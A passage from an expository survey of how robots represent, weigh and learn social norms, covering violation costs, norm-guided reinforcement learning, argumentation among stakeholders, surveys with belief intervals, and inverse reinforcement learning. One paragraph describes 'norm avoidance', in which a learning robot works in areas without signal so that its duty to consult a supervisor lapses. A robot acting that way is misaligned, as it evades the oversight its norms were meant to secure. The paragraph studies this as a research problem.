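Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, partly make up for this loss by counting the objects involved in a violation. A robot that steals a watch and a pair of glasses then incurs twice the penalty of one that steals only the watch. Counting would also matter in a trolley dilemma, where harming one person would save several others. If the designer writes "no human is ever injured" as a single formula and doesn't count people, five injuries incur the same penalty as one.

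The two approaches would make a robot behave quite differently at the patient's bedside. Suppose that giving the drug without consulting carries a penalty of 50 and each minute of pain a penalty of 1, ignoring discounting. A robot that adds up penalties will wait if it expects the connection back within 50 minutes. Otherwise it will give the drug at once, since waiting first would only add to the total. A robot that ranks consulting strictly above pain relief would let the patient suffer all day. One with the opposite ranking would give the drug immediately, even if the supervisor were due back in a minute. The robot that adds up penalties comes closest to the human carer Scheutz describes. If the drug were morphine, though, many people would prefer a robot that always consulted first, however much pain the patient was in.

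Strict priority works badly when actions carry risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some chance of a collision, and staying in the garage carries none. Since no lower norm or goal can make up for even a tiny increase in that chance, the car never leaves the garage. The shopping example avoids this problem only because nothing in the store happens by chance.

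Likewise, if a designer, alarmed by the 1-in-250 risk, kept raising the weight for injury, the vacuum robot would eventually do nothing except guard people against remote dangers. Any robot that does something useful near people poses some risk to them, and weights at least make explicit how much risk is accepted.

### Learning from penalties

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner requires the probabilities of outcomes in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error, using numerical rewards and penalties. Researchers can teach such a program norms by penalizing violations, but someone has to decide when a violation has occurred and how large the penalty should be.

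*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover for the first of these jobs. The prover receives the facts of the situation and the norms, written in a logic in which one rule can override another. If it can prove that the learner's action is forbidden, the learner gets a penalty. Neufeld calls this norm-guided reinforcement learning. The test was a tiny version of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and can earn extra points by eating a ghost. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent", and under further rules, eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, which is not benevolent.

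After 9,000 training games, an ordinary learner ate 0.85 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of its games. Neufeld trained one norm-guided learner on a weighted sum of points and penalties. Another used strict priority, choosing the best-scoring action among those with the fewest expected violations. The game had one ethical and one practical objective, and both norm-guided learners arrived at the same policy, eating 0.14 ghosts per game and winning 82% of their games.

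Neufeld also tested a filter that blocks forbidden actions during play. With the ordinary learner, it stopped ghost-eating entirely, but the win rate dropped to 46.6%. That learner had not planned for the prohibition, so it had to change course when the filter blocked it. Norm-guided learners had learned to plan around the prohibition, so with the filter they ate almost no ghosts and won 86.3% of games.

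This version handles conflicts poorly. When the logic ranks one norm above another, obeying the higher norm counts as full compliance, with no penalty for breaking the lower one. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who speeds to the hospital with a dying child. It is less convincing when the agent caused the conflict. A care robot that could not call the supervisor because it forgot to charge its radio would get no penalty for giving the drug alone, so it would have no reason to charge the radio next time. A violation cost would give it a reason, because the robot would then be penalized for every suspended norm, whoever caused the conflict.

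The method also handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. These are duties that apply after another norm has been broken, such as apologizing after an interruption. Once the robot has broken the first norm, it gets the same penalty whether or not it makes amends.

Later work replaced the theorem prover with LTL formulas that describe violations, each with its own penalty. This technique is called the normative restraining bolt, after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) shows how to calculate the smallest penalties that make a learner respect a strict ranking of norms. In its example, a simulated merchant must reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through one. With only the norm about danger,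 the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided a second one, although the route through the second offered more goods.

The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though reaching the market was the more important norm. Selling at the market also earns rewards, and a penalty only has to be large enough to change what the merchant chooses to do. The penalties therefore don't measure how wrong each violation is or show which norm has priority, and a different map would need different ones. Calculating them for these two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

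Because of that drawback and the car in the garage, Neufeld and colleagues adopted a looser scheme in their 2026 paper. Instead of calculating the penalties, they use a search program that tries many combinations, trains learners with each one and scores the results. The score is how well the learner plays plus, for each norm, the share of possible violations it avoided times bʳ, where r is the norm's rank. A very large b amounts to strict priority, while a b close to 1 makes everything count about equally. They set b to 10, so a big improvement on a lower-ranked norm can make up for a slight decline on a higher-ranked one.

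In one test in a larger Pac-Man maze, two norms conflicted. Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts, but a higher-priority norm required him to eat one before the score reached 100. With the better of two learning algorithms, he missed the deadline in fewer than 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, about as few as the higher norm allows. With the other, he missed it in 41% of games and won only 18%. In a related test, where Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts, raising b improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

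Both algorithms also handled contrary-to-duty obligations. When a further norm required Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, they learned to do so almost without fail. Because the learners are neural networks, they don't have to store every combination of game and automaton states, the number of which still grows exponentially with the number of norms. But the search for penalties is slow, because it involved training five learners on each of 100 combinations of penalties for every set of norms, and a single learner could take five hours. No set had more than three norms. Someone also has to choose b, which is a moral judgment about how much more a greater norm counts than a lesser one.

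### Letting stakeholders argue

In all these methods, one designer provides the weights or the ranking, unless the robot infers them from how people behave. The Jiminy architecture, developed by Liao and colleagues, starts from the fact that several parties have a stake in what a machine does. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, describes how it works for a smart home whose stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system.

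The stakeholders can't be consulted on every decision, so a program called Jiminy represents each of them by an "avatar" with that party's norms and arguments. Arguments can attack one another, and an argument is accepted if nothing attacks it or if other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Jiminy first checks whether the accepted arguments settle the dilemma. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' norms and knowledge and tries again. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the given context.

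At the bedside, the hospital's avatar might argue that the robot must consult because drugs can harm patients. The patient's avatar could reply that this drug has no harmful side effects for this patient. If this reply is accepted, the duty to consult no longer applies, and the conflict is resolved without anyone having to assign a numerical weight to pain. The reply would fail if the drug were morphine. Argumentation can therefore take account of the reason for a rule, which weights and ranks leave out. The robot can also use the accepted arguments later to explain its choice.

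Alcaraz lists several drawbacks. Stakeholders must put everything they know into their avatars, where others can use it against them, so a manufacturer may prefer to disclose very little. Building the arguments takes a lot of expert knowledge and computing time. Jiminy also picks actions before their consequences are known, and it cannot handle uncertainty.

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, therefore combines the avatars with norm-guided reinforcement learning. The avatars debate only whether a norm applies in the situation the learner has brought about. For example, a taxi is not allowed to stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar claims an exception for taxis, and the law enforcement avatar defeats the exception if there is a parking spot nearby. If the norm stands and the taxi broke it, the learner records a violation. It keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations,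 so no fare, however high, can outweigh a violation.

When two norms still conflict after the debate, the designer must decide how to compare violations. In its basic form, π-NoCCHIO treats all norms as equally important and minimizes the number of violations. Alcaraz notes that a designer could instead rank the norms or give them weights, and that with weights, many light violations can outweigh a single heavy one.

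Exceptions can also let a robot evade its norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If a robot's duty to consult lapses whenever it has no connection, a robot that learns from rewards may learn to work in parts of the building without a signal because it finishes faster there. In Alcaraz's view, writing the norms more carefully is not enough, because designers have overlooked comparable flaws throughout the history of computing. The thesis proposes ways for the learner itself to limit such behavior and tests them in small artificial environments.

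## Learning norms from what people report

The planners described so far need someone to write down the norms before the robot can act. A designer can guess some of them, but a hospital ward or a school has many norms that outsiders don't know. The simplest solution is to ask the people who follow them, and psychologists have two ways to do this.

In a norm generation study, people look at a scene and list the norms that come to mind. Sarathy and colleagues ran one with 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used the task from Malle and Austerweil's 2021 study, which gave people a minute per picture, but each person saw four pictures and listed only one type of norm. For the library, 84% of those who listed permissions mentioned reading and 68% mentioned studying, but only 32% mentioned using computers. For the jogging path, 87% mentioned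 running. Answers depended heavily on the scene. Of the 56 most common permissions (seven for each of eight scenes), only five came up in more than one scene.

Most of the people who didn't list computers for the library probably didn't think of them in the time they had, so the 32% doesn't mean that the rest believe libraries forbid them. A norm detection study avoids this problem by showing people particular actions and asking whether each one fits the scene. Sarathy and colleagues gave 360 people 14 actions per scene. Seven were the actions that people in the first study had listed most often for that scene. The other seven came from the top lists of other scenes, so the library list included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and washing hands (from a public bathroom).

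People accepted 97.2% of the actions permitted in a scene and 66.1% of those imported from other scenes. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. A robot that carried its permissions between places would therefore contradict people's answers about a third of the time, and more than half the time when it entered a library.

A robot needs to learn more than what people are permitted to do. "Being quiet" was among the top seven things people said one is allowed to do in a library, but a robot that had learned only that being quiet is allowed would treat noise as acceptable too.

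In 2020, Malle and colleagues compared prescriptions and prohibitions in the same way, with 80 people listing norms and 100 judging them. People accepted 92% to 93% of a scene's own prescriptions and about half of those from other scenes. For prohibitions, the rates were roughly 80% and 70%, so prohibitions carried over between scenes more than prescriptions did, as in the 2021 study. A survey team would therefore have to collect prescriptions for each scene but could reuse many prohibitions.

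### Turning answers into intervals

Sarathy and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that turns such answers into norms with belief intervals. Each interval [α, β] shows how strongly the evidence supports a norm and how much uncertainty remains. Each row of the input holds one respondent's answers about one scene, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and a third symbol for no answer, plus a weight for that respondent. All respondents had equal weight in the test, but a designer could give a librarian more weight than a visitor.

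With six actions there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rows of yes and no, and the algorithm starts without favoring any of them. Every norm therefore begins at [0, 1], which stands for complete ignorance. The algorithm then takes the respondents one at a time and updates both ends of each interval:

new α = p₁ · old α + p₂ · (α given this answer)

new β = p₁ · old β + p₂ · (β given this answer)

The term in brackets is 1 in both lines for a plain yes and 0 for a plain no. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. p₁ sets how much of its earlier belief the robot keeps, and p₂ sets how far a new answer moves that belief. If p₂ is 0.1, a first yes changes the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. If the next person says no, it becomes [0.09, 0.9], and another yes makes it [0.18, 0.91].

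The gap between the two ends shrinks by the same factor, p₁, after every plain answer, so the interval's width depends on how many people have answered, and what they said affects only its position. Later answers also count for more than earlier ones. With p₂ at 0.1, the last ten answers carry about 65% of the weight, so ten consecutive noes would outweigh any number of earlier yeses. With a smaller p₂, recent answers sway the robot's estimate less, but it needs more answers before the interval narrows. Sarathy and colleagues also ran the algorithm over the same data many times in random order, and got estimates close to those from a single pass.

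The researchers tested the algorithm on the answers of 30 people for each of two scenes, a library and a jogging path. Four of the six actions were the same in both: running, sitting, walking and washing hands. The algorithm correctly learned that running is wrong in a library and fine on a jogging path, because it keeps a separate set of norms for each context. An answer about the path does not change the library's interval. Counting the yes answers for each scene would have worked as well here. The interval is more useful where answers are few or missing.

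In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle show this with two simulated agents that learn from the survey answers while walking from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 is unsure near the doorway and counts what it observes there toward both rooms.

| Is it permitted? | Share who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
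|---|---|---|---|
| talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Agent 1 has no answers about drinking in the library, so its interval correctly stays at [0, 1]. Agent 2 has an estimate for drinking in the library, but it comes from answers about the boardroom. Agent 2 also estimates that talking in the library is probably acceptable, with an interval that is narrower than Agent 1's but doesn't contain the true share. Mixing up the rooms gave it more data for each, which made it more confident but less accurate. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover that it is bad at recognizing contexts by comparing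 its intervals with survey results.

### Weighing what people say

Outside surveys, people state norms unprompted and sometimes insincerely. Someone who says "You must wear shoes" may be expressing their own view or repeating their boss's. Two computer scientists at Northwestern University have developed a theory of how to learn a group's norms from such testimony. Like the interval algorithm, it is based on Dempster-Shafer theory.

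In one example, someone visits a remote island. Mary, a friend who has moved there, whispers in the library that one doesn't have to wear shoes in public. Later Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put shoes on. For the islanders as a group, wearing shoes in public must be required, optional or forbidden. Mary's remark rules out "required" but doesn't show which of the other two is true, so the theory assigns her evidence to "not required" as a whole.

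The visitor thinks Mary's remark is 0.9 reliable. The remaining 0.1 goes to "no information", which is compatible with everything. Demarcus was under pressure, so his remark gets only 0.3. Dempster's rule of combination multiplies each part of one person's evidence by each part of the other's:

| | Mary: not required (0.9) | Mary: no information (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Demarcus: required (0.3)** | contradiction, 0.27 | required, 0.03 |
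| **Demarcus: no information (0.7)** | not required, 0.63 | open, 0.07 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. This gives 0.863 to "not required" and 0.041 to "required", and leaves 0.096 undecided. The interval for "not required" is therefore [0.863, 0.959]. Its center is 0.911, just over the 0.9 needed under the theory for the visitor to conclude that the islanders hold the norm. If the visitor had rated Demarcus at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the center would have been 0.891, too low to draw that conclusion.

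The theory starts from five axioms about how a learner should combine testimony:

1. Agreement between speakers strengthens what they agree on (conjunctive pooling).
2. The order in which the learner combines the remarks makes no difference (commutativity).
3. Neither does the way the learner groups them (associativity).
4. Combining a remark with itself changes nothing (idempotence).
5. No speaker's testimony can wipe out another's (non-dictatorship).

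Dempster's rule satisfies the first three and fails the last two. If the visitor dwells on Mary's remark and combines it with itself, belief in "not required" rises from 0.9 to 0.99 without any new evidence. And if the visitor trusts Mary completely, with a reliability of 1, the rule discards Demarcus's contradicting remark, and "not required" ends at 1 whatever the visitor thinks of him. To fix these problems, the learner always keeps some doubt about a speaker, by default 0.1, and tracks which remarks it has already combined so that none counts twice. A person who makes the same point in ten separate conversations is still counted ten times, so the two researchers plan to test a version that uses only each speaker's latest remark.

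The reliability of people's reports is harder to estimate. In the theory, hearers estimate how often they would say what they really believe in a similar situation and assume that others are the same. A robot has no experience of situations such as being scolded in front of customers, and the researchers concede that they don't yet know how an artificial agent would start making these estimates.

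Another difficulty is that the theory treats one member's belief as the group's. The 0.9 measures whether Mary is sincere, but a sincere islander can still hold an unusual view. Suppose the community is divided, with 60 islanders saying that shoes are required and 40 saying that they aren't, and each remark is 0.5 reliable. Dempster's rule then puts belief in "required" above 0.999, because each extra remark on the larger side multiplies its advantage. The algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues breaks the second axiom, since later answers weigh more, but given the same 100 answers in random order, its interval would typically lie around 0.6. That result is much more useful to a robot that will also meet the 40 who disagree.

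### Robots that ask

A robot can also ask the questions itself. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, the experimenters drove the Pepper robot through ten rooms on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each room, Pepper guessed the kind of place from its camera images, and a person confirmed or corrected the guess. Eight of the ten guesses were right. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether it was allowed to do one of six things, such as talking loudly, walking or "watching" (capturing images). An experimenter typed the answers, based on the results of earlier norm studies. Three questions took about ten seconds.

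Pepper learned that it could talk loudly only in the kitchen and that it must not watch in the bathroom. But the first person's answer set the interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], which means certainty. The algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues starts at [0, 1] to avoid such overconfidence. When Pepper heard in one library that quiet talking was not permitted, and in the next that it was, the interval became [0, 0.5]. This counts half of the evidence against quiet talking and none for it, although one of the two answers was a yes.

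Pepper also picked its questions at random. It asked twice whether it could be quiet in a library but never asked whether it could capture images in a classroom or an office. A robot that can ask only three questions should probably ask first about the actions that would upset people most if it got them wrong.

Researchers have used the same algorithm to learn norms of politeness. A customer rarely tells a waiter "Get me some noodles", because "Could I have some noodles?" is more polite, and a robot waiter would need to recognize that question as a request. In *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) first asked 163 people online to write down what the speaker of such a sentence might mean. Then 37 people on a college campus judged six possible meanings for each of five sentences, imagining that they were or were not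 a waiter, in a restaurant or at a friend's house. When the listener was a waiter, 84% thought "Can you get some noodles?" meant that the speaker wanted the listener to get them some noodles, and the algorithm gave this meaning the interval [0.57, 0.84].

To choose which of these rules a robot should adopt, Wen and colleagues kept every rule whose interval was centered above a threshold. At 0.5 they kept 115 of 270 rules, and at 0.81 they kept six. None of the six depended on both the place and the listener's job, because rules that specific had fewer answers and wider intervals. Rules that applied everywhere had 74 answers behind them and intervals about 0.08 wide, while rules for one place and one job had only 17 to 20 answers. If their intervals narrowed at the same rate as answers accumulated, they would still be about 0.5 wide, so their centers couldn't exceed 0.75 even if everyone agreed.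 A strict threshold therefore removed the rules that were most sensitive to context. Wen and colleagues left testing the rules on a robot for future work.

### From a first list to a working robot

Malle and colleagues include the survey methods in a longer procedure for preparing a robot for a job. The first step is to choose the community and the robot's role, such as a nurse's assistant on one ward, and collect the norms for its typical situations. These norms come from surveys, interviews, nurses' training materials and hospital manuals. They form a "starting norm base", which the researchers expect to be incomplete.

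The second step is to put these norms into a program without a body. The program then plays Malle and colleagues' norm-learning game, in which people correct its proposals. A teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take medication to Ms. Jones's room. If it mistakes the situation, the teacher names the right one. If it lacks a norm, the teacher adds it, for example that it must ask the chief physician before picking up pain medication. If it gives a norm the wrong strength, for example by entering through an open door before announcing itself, the teacher says which action matters more. The game is especially suited to teaching prohibitions, because a robot that only watches well-behaved people sees few violations to learn from, while in the game it can propose a bad action without harming anyone.

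Corrections turn the starting list into a "refined norm base". The game then moves from text to virtual reality, where people watch a simulated robot act in a simulated ward. The robot starts real work only when it reliably follows the norms and people trust it, and it keeps learning on the job.

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. At each turn they could either tell it what to do or evaluate what it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods. They switched between the two depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it had learned so far. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) add that the choice also depends on the teacher's growing trust in the robot. Brown University lists a 2025 paper by the same two researchers.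 According to its title, teaching methods shape what people expect of a robot learner, but the robot's performance determines their trust.

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* describes an algorithm for a robot that has to learn from a mixture of instructions and grades. The algorithm learns from both at once by treating the norms of a context as a reward function, which gives the numbers a planner tries to maximize. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, using a simulated grid of 50 squares and other programs as teachers. The learner had to reach a goal and stay out of prohibited rooms. A mixture of about 70% instruction and 30% grading worked best. Teaching worked badly when the programs graded each move by the long-run results of the learner's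 current behavior. Far-sighted learners reached the goal but broke norms on the way, while short-sighted learners kept the norms but rarely reached the goal.

Staying out of a room is an easy norm for such an algorithm to learn because the reward depends on location. The grid world doesn't test norms about how to do something, such as delivering news politely. It also had no human teachers, and the healthcare study had human teachers but only a simulated robot. In all of these studies, the last stage, in which a robot works on a ward with norms it learned from the people there, is still a plan.

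### Whom to ask, and about whom

In the survey, 42% said that talking in a library is permitted. If a norm exists only when enough people follow it and demand it, this could mean that there is no norm against talking, or that two groups have different norms. Or people may have pictured different parts of the library, since talking at the checkout desk is not like talking in the reading room. The belief interval is the same in all three cases, but a robot should do something different in each. If the community is divided, the robot might keep quiet near people who mind. If people pictured different spots, the robot needs to treat them as separate contexts. Hsiung and colleagues call disagreement a fundamental challenge for robots that learn norms, and suggest that a robot might ask people to resolve it.

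Who takes part in the survey matters for the same reason. Online workers can say what people do in libraries in general, but they don't know the customs of a particular hospital ward. Malle and colleagues therefore want the teachers in their game to come from the place where the robot will work. Somebody still has to decide whether "the community" means the nurses, the patients or both.

These surveys all ask what a person may do in a scene, but norms also depend on relationships, and people may expect different things of a machine. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, sort the norms of relationships by four functions: care, transaction (keeping exchanges fair), hierarchy and mating. Friends owe each other care, for instance, and a boss may give orders to an employee. In one of their examples, a chatbot declines to discuss personal matters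 with a lonely user, which would look like a fault in a mental health app but a sensible limit in a math tutor. Because an AI doesn't get tired, probably has no experiences and is provided by a company, the norms of a human role may not carry over to it unchanged.

Reinecke and Earp proposed to measure the difference by asking people the same questions about both kinds of relationship. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues report first results from 432 US adults in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*. Participants imagined the world ten years ahead and rated how the two parties should behave in seven relationships, including teacher and student, close friends, and supervisor and assistant. Some rated relationships between two humans, and others rated relationships between a human and a superintelligent AI. People who endorsed care between human friends often resisted it between a human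 and an AI. Participants also wanted humans to keep equal or greater authority in nearly all relationships. For example, they thought a student should have as much say as an AI teacher. Some norms were similar for humans and AI, as people rejected romance between teacher and student in either case and had much the same expectations about fair exchange between romantic partners.

These results concern an imagined superintelligence, and people may judge a simple hospital robot differently. Still, they are a reason not to copy a human nurse's norms into a robot nurse. A survey might find that patients think nurses should tell them to stay in bed, while the same patients would object to a robot that did so. Asking directly what the robot should do would reveal this difference, though most people would be answering without ever having worked with such a robot.

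## Inferring norms from what people do

People follow some norms that they would never think to list in a survey. A nurse may speak more softly near open doors without having put this into words, but a robot on the ward could notice it. Watching takes none of the staff's time, and it shows the robot the norms of that ward rather than of hospitals in general. The hard part is inferring a rule about what people should do from a record of what they did.

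The best-known method for this kind of learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the best behavior for given rewards, by inferring rewards that would make observed behavior sensible. Its input is a Markov decision process (MDP) without rewards and a set of demonstrations, each a list of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. IRL assumes that the demonstrator acted nearly optimally for some unknown reward function, and searches for a function whose best policy would produce much the same behavior. The program can then use those rewards to plan in situations that nobody demonstrated.

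Suppose a nurse pushing a cart always goes around a treatment room, even though going through it would be four steps shorter. If every step carries a penalty of 1, the learner can infer that crossing the room carries a penalty of at least 4 for this nurse. It can't tell whether that penalty is 5 or 5,000, because the nurse would make the detour either way. The nurse may also be following a preference, such as liking the view from the corridor, rather than a norm.

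Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem of inferring rewards from behavior ill-posed because many reward functions explain the same behavior. Even a reward of zero everywhere explains it, because every policy is then equally good. Researchers therefore add a criterion, such as looking for rewards whose best policy reaches states with certain features about as often as the demonstrator did.

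### Why rewards are a poor fit for norms

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to align machines with human values. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected that IRL alone can't teach a machine norms.

One of their reasons is that people can't easily read or correct the result. A learned reward function is a set of numbers attached to states and actions. If a robot cuts into lines, the numbers responsible are hard to find, and telling the robot "that's not how a line works" changes none of them. A person standing in line can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how lines work, but the robot can't, because the numbers contain neither reason.

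Rewards also mix what people prefer with what they owe each other. IRL represents the nurse's detour as reward whether the nurse is following a rule about treatment rooms or just likes the corridor. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated shopper who has 50 dollars and wants a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to them. Buying it brings 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper gets caught, so a shopper who only maximizes reward will steal whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 0.3. A robot that learned from this shopper by IRL would learn to steal as well. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a bad example can mislead any machine that learns morality by watching, but they argue that IRL's opacity makes the robot harder to correct afterward, for instance by talking to it.

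A third objection is that the rewards in an MDP depend only on the present step. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give the example of a robot that should care for an ailing person only while that person consents. The person occasionally signals consent or withdraws it, and the robot has to remember the latest signal. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express this norm as a rule that always holds: after the person consents, the robot provides care until they withdraw consent, and after they withdraw it, the robot provides none until they consent again.

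In the simulation, each signal came with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the state recorded only the present signal and whether the robot had just provided care. A planner given the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and a standard IRL program learned from them. Over 500 trials, the resulting robot provided care without consent or withheld it from someone who wanted it in 30% to 70% of the steps, compared with 50% for a robot that guessed.

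An IRL programmer could fix this case by including in the state whether the person currently consents. But Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer would then have to know which parts of the past matter, which is nearly the same as already knowing the norm. If the designer included the whole past, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalize. They grant that a program could learn what to remember along with the rewards, for example with a recurrent neural network, but people would find such a network hard to read. So the objection about time applies to IRL in its standard form, and the objection about readability applies to more of its variants.

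### Searching for a formula

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents a method that searches for a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula instead of a reward function and scores each candidate on two measures.

The first is how well the formula explains the demonstrations. The program calculates the violation cost of the demonstrated behavior, the measure that Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner minimizes, and subtracts the violation cost of acting at random in the same environment. Lower results are better. A formula such as "always stay on the planet" scores zero, because random behavior satisfies it just as every demonstration does. Without the subtraction, it would look like an excellent norm.

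The second measure is simplicity, which is the number of symbols in the formula. "Always good" has two.

Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas by genetic programming, a method modeled on evolution. The program stores each formula as a tree, with operators such as "until" at the branching points and facts such as "room clean" at the ends. It keeps a population of 100 formulas, favors those that do well, and makes new ones by swapping branches between them or altering a branch at random. After 50 generations it returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both simplicity and fit. A designer then has to choose between simpler formulas and ones that fit better.

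They ran this search 20 times in each of two small worlds. In SlimChance, an agent can either try to reach a good state or not, and trying works only 1% of the time. The demonstrator followed the norm "always good" and so tried at every step, but reached the good state only once in three ten-step demonstrations. When the program used only what happened, it found the correct formula in two of the 20 runs and returned a formula that nothing can satisfy in the other 18. When it used the demonstrator's chosen actions and their expected results, it returned the correct formula in all 20. A robot that watches a nurse try, mostly without success, to get a patient to eat could likewise judge the nurse by the outcomes or by the attempts.

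In CleaningWorld, a vacuum robot with a small battery was in a dirty room. Its norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. All 20 runs returned "always room clean" and "always eventually room clean", although the room never got clean during the demonstrations. None returned the actual norm. The search found it, but "always eventually room clean" was shorter and scored slightly better on fit.

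Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas may describe the behavior better, since they lead to the same actions. The actions match in this world because vacuuming is the only way to get a room clean. In a house with a broom or a helpful child, a robot that had learned "room clean" could sweep or leave the work to the child, while the original norm would still require it to vacuum. Norms often prescribe a way of acting as well as a result, and a learner that prefers short formulas will tend to drop the way of acting unless the demonstrations require it. It may drop exceptions for the same reason.

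The search is also slow. With the action-based measure, CleaningWorld took about nine hours, although it has only 77 states. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. The consent norm needs 15 symbols, but no formula that came up in at least two runs of these tests had more than five. Kasenberg and colleagues say the method could find the consent norm in principle but would take a long time. They tested it instead on 50 grid worlds with random rewards, where the demonstrator followed no norm. In many of these, a robot that followed the inferred "norms" collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Wrongly assuming that a norm lies behind the behavior may therefore do little harm to the robot's performance, but the robot would be treating a preference as a norm.

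In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) restrict the search to combinations of three kinds of requirement: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually be complete, or one subtask must come before another. Their program also assigns probabilities to the formulas. In a simulated domain and a real task of setting a dinner table, the inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones.

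Their program favors formulas with more requirements, the opposite of Kasenberg and Scheutz's search. When an acceptable demonstration satisfies two candidate formulas, the one with more requirements gains on the other by a factor of 2 for each extra requirement. Five such demonstrations therefore favor a formula with one extra requirement by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. The reasoning is that demonstrations are unlikely to satisfy a long list of requirements by accident. But if everyone in a family happens to put down the fork before the knife, the program may well treat that order as a requirement. Kasenberg and Scheutz's search is prone to miss parts of a norm, while this program is prone to mistake coincidences for norms, and the demonstrations alone can't show which mistake the robot is making.

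### How much each norm weighs

A robot that knows the norms must still know which one to break when they conflict. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, the norms are given as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a program infers their weights from behavior. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes the procedure. The program computes the policy that minimizes violation cost under some set of weights, compares it with the observed behavior, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. It repeats this until they match as well as possible.

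The measure of the mismatch is relative entropy. For a single situation it is

D = Σₐ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) is how often the demonstrator chose action a and q(a) is how often the policy would choose it. If a nurse interrupts a phone call to warn someone in eight of ten cases, and the policy would do so in five, D = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. If the policy also interrupted in eight of ten cases, D would be 0.

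An observer can infer the weights of norms only from behavior in situations where the norms conflict, and even then can often infer only a limit on them. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot, with weights of 40,000 for injuries and 200 for damage to itself, vacuumed up broken glass when it could not warn anyone. With a weight of 1,600 for injuries it would have done the same, because leaving the glass for a single step would have carried a penalty of 1 + 1,600 × 0.125 = 201, more than the 200 for damaging itself. An observer could not tell the two robots apart from this behavior, but the first would damage itself to spare a person any risk of injury above 1 in 200, and the second only above 1 in 8. A robot that learns its weights from everyday behavior may therefore match people closely in ordinary situations but differ from them in an emergency.

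People also differ in what they care about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues designed a program that learns what each value means in a given domain, expressed as a numerical measure of how well an action or state serves that value. It also learns a person's "value system", the weights that person gives to the values. The designer names the relevant values in advance, and the program learns the rest from demonstrations and from comparisons in which someone prefers one course of action to another. The researchers evaluated the method on simulated firefighting and on drivers' choice of route in a road network modeled on Shanghai's. The second case was hard because the values were correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the cheapest, for instance, a driver's choice of that road doesn't show whether time or money matters more to them.

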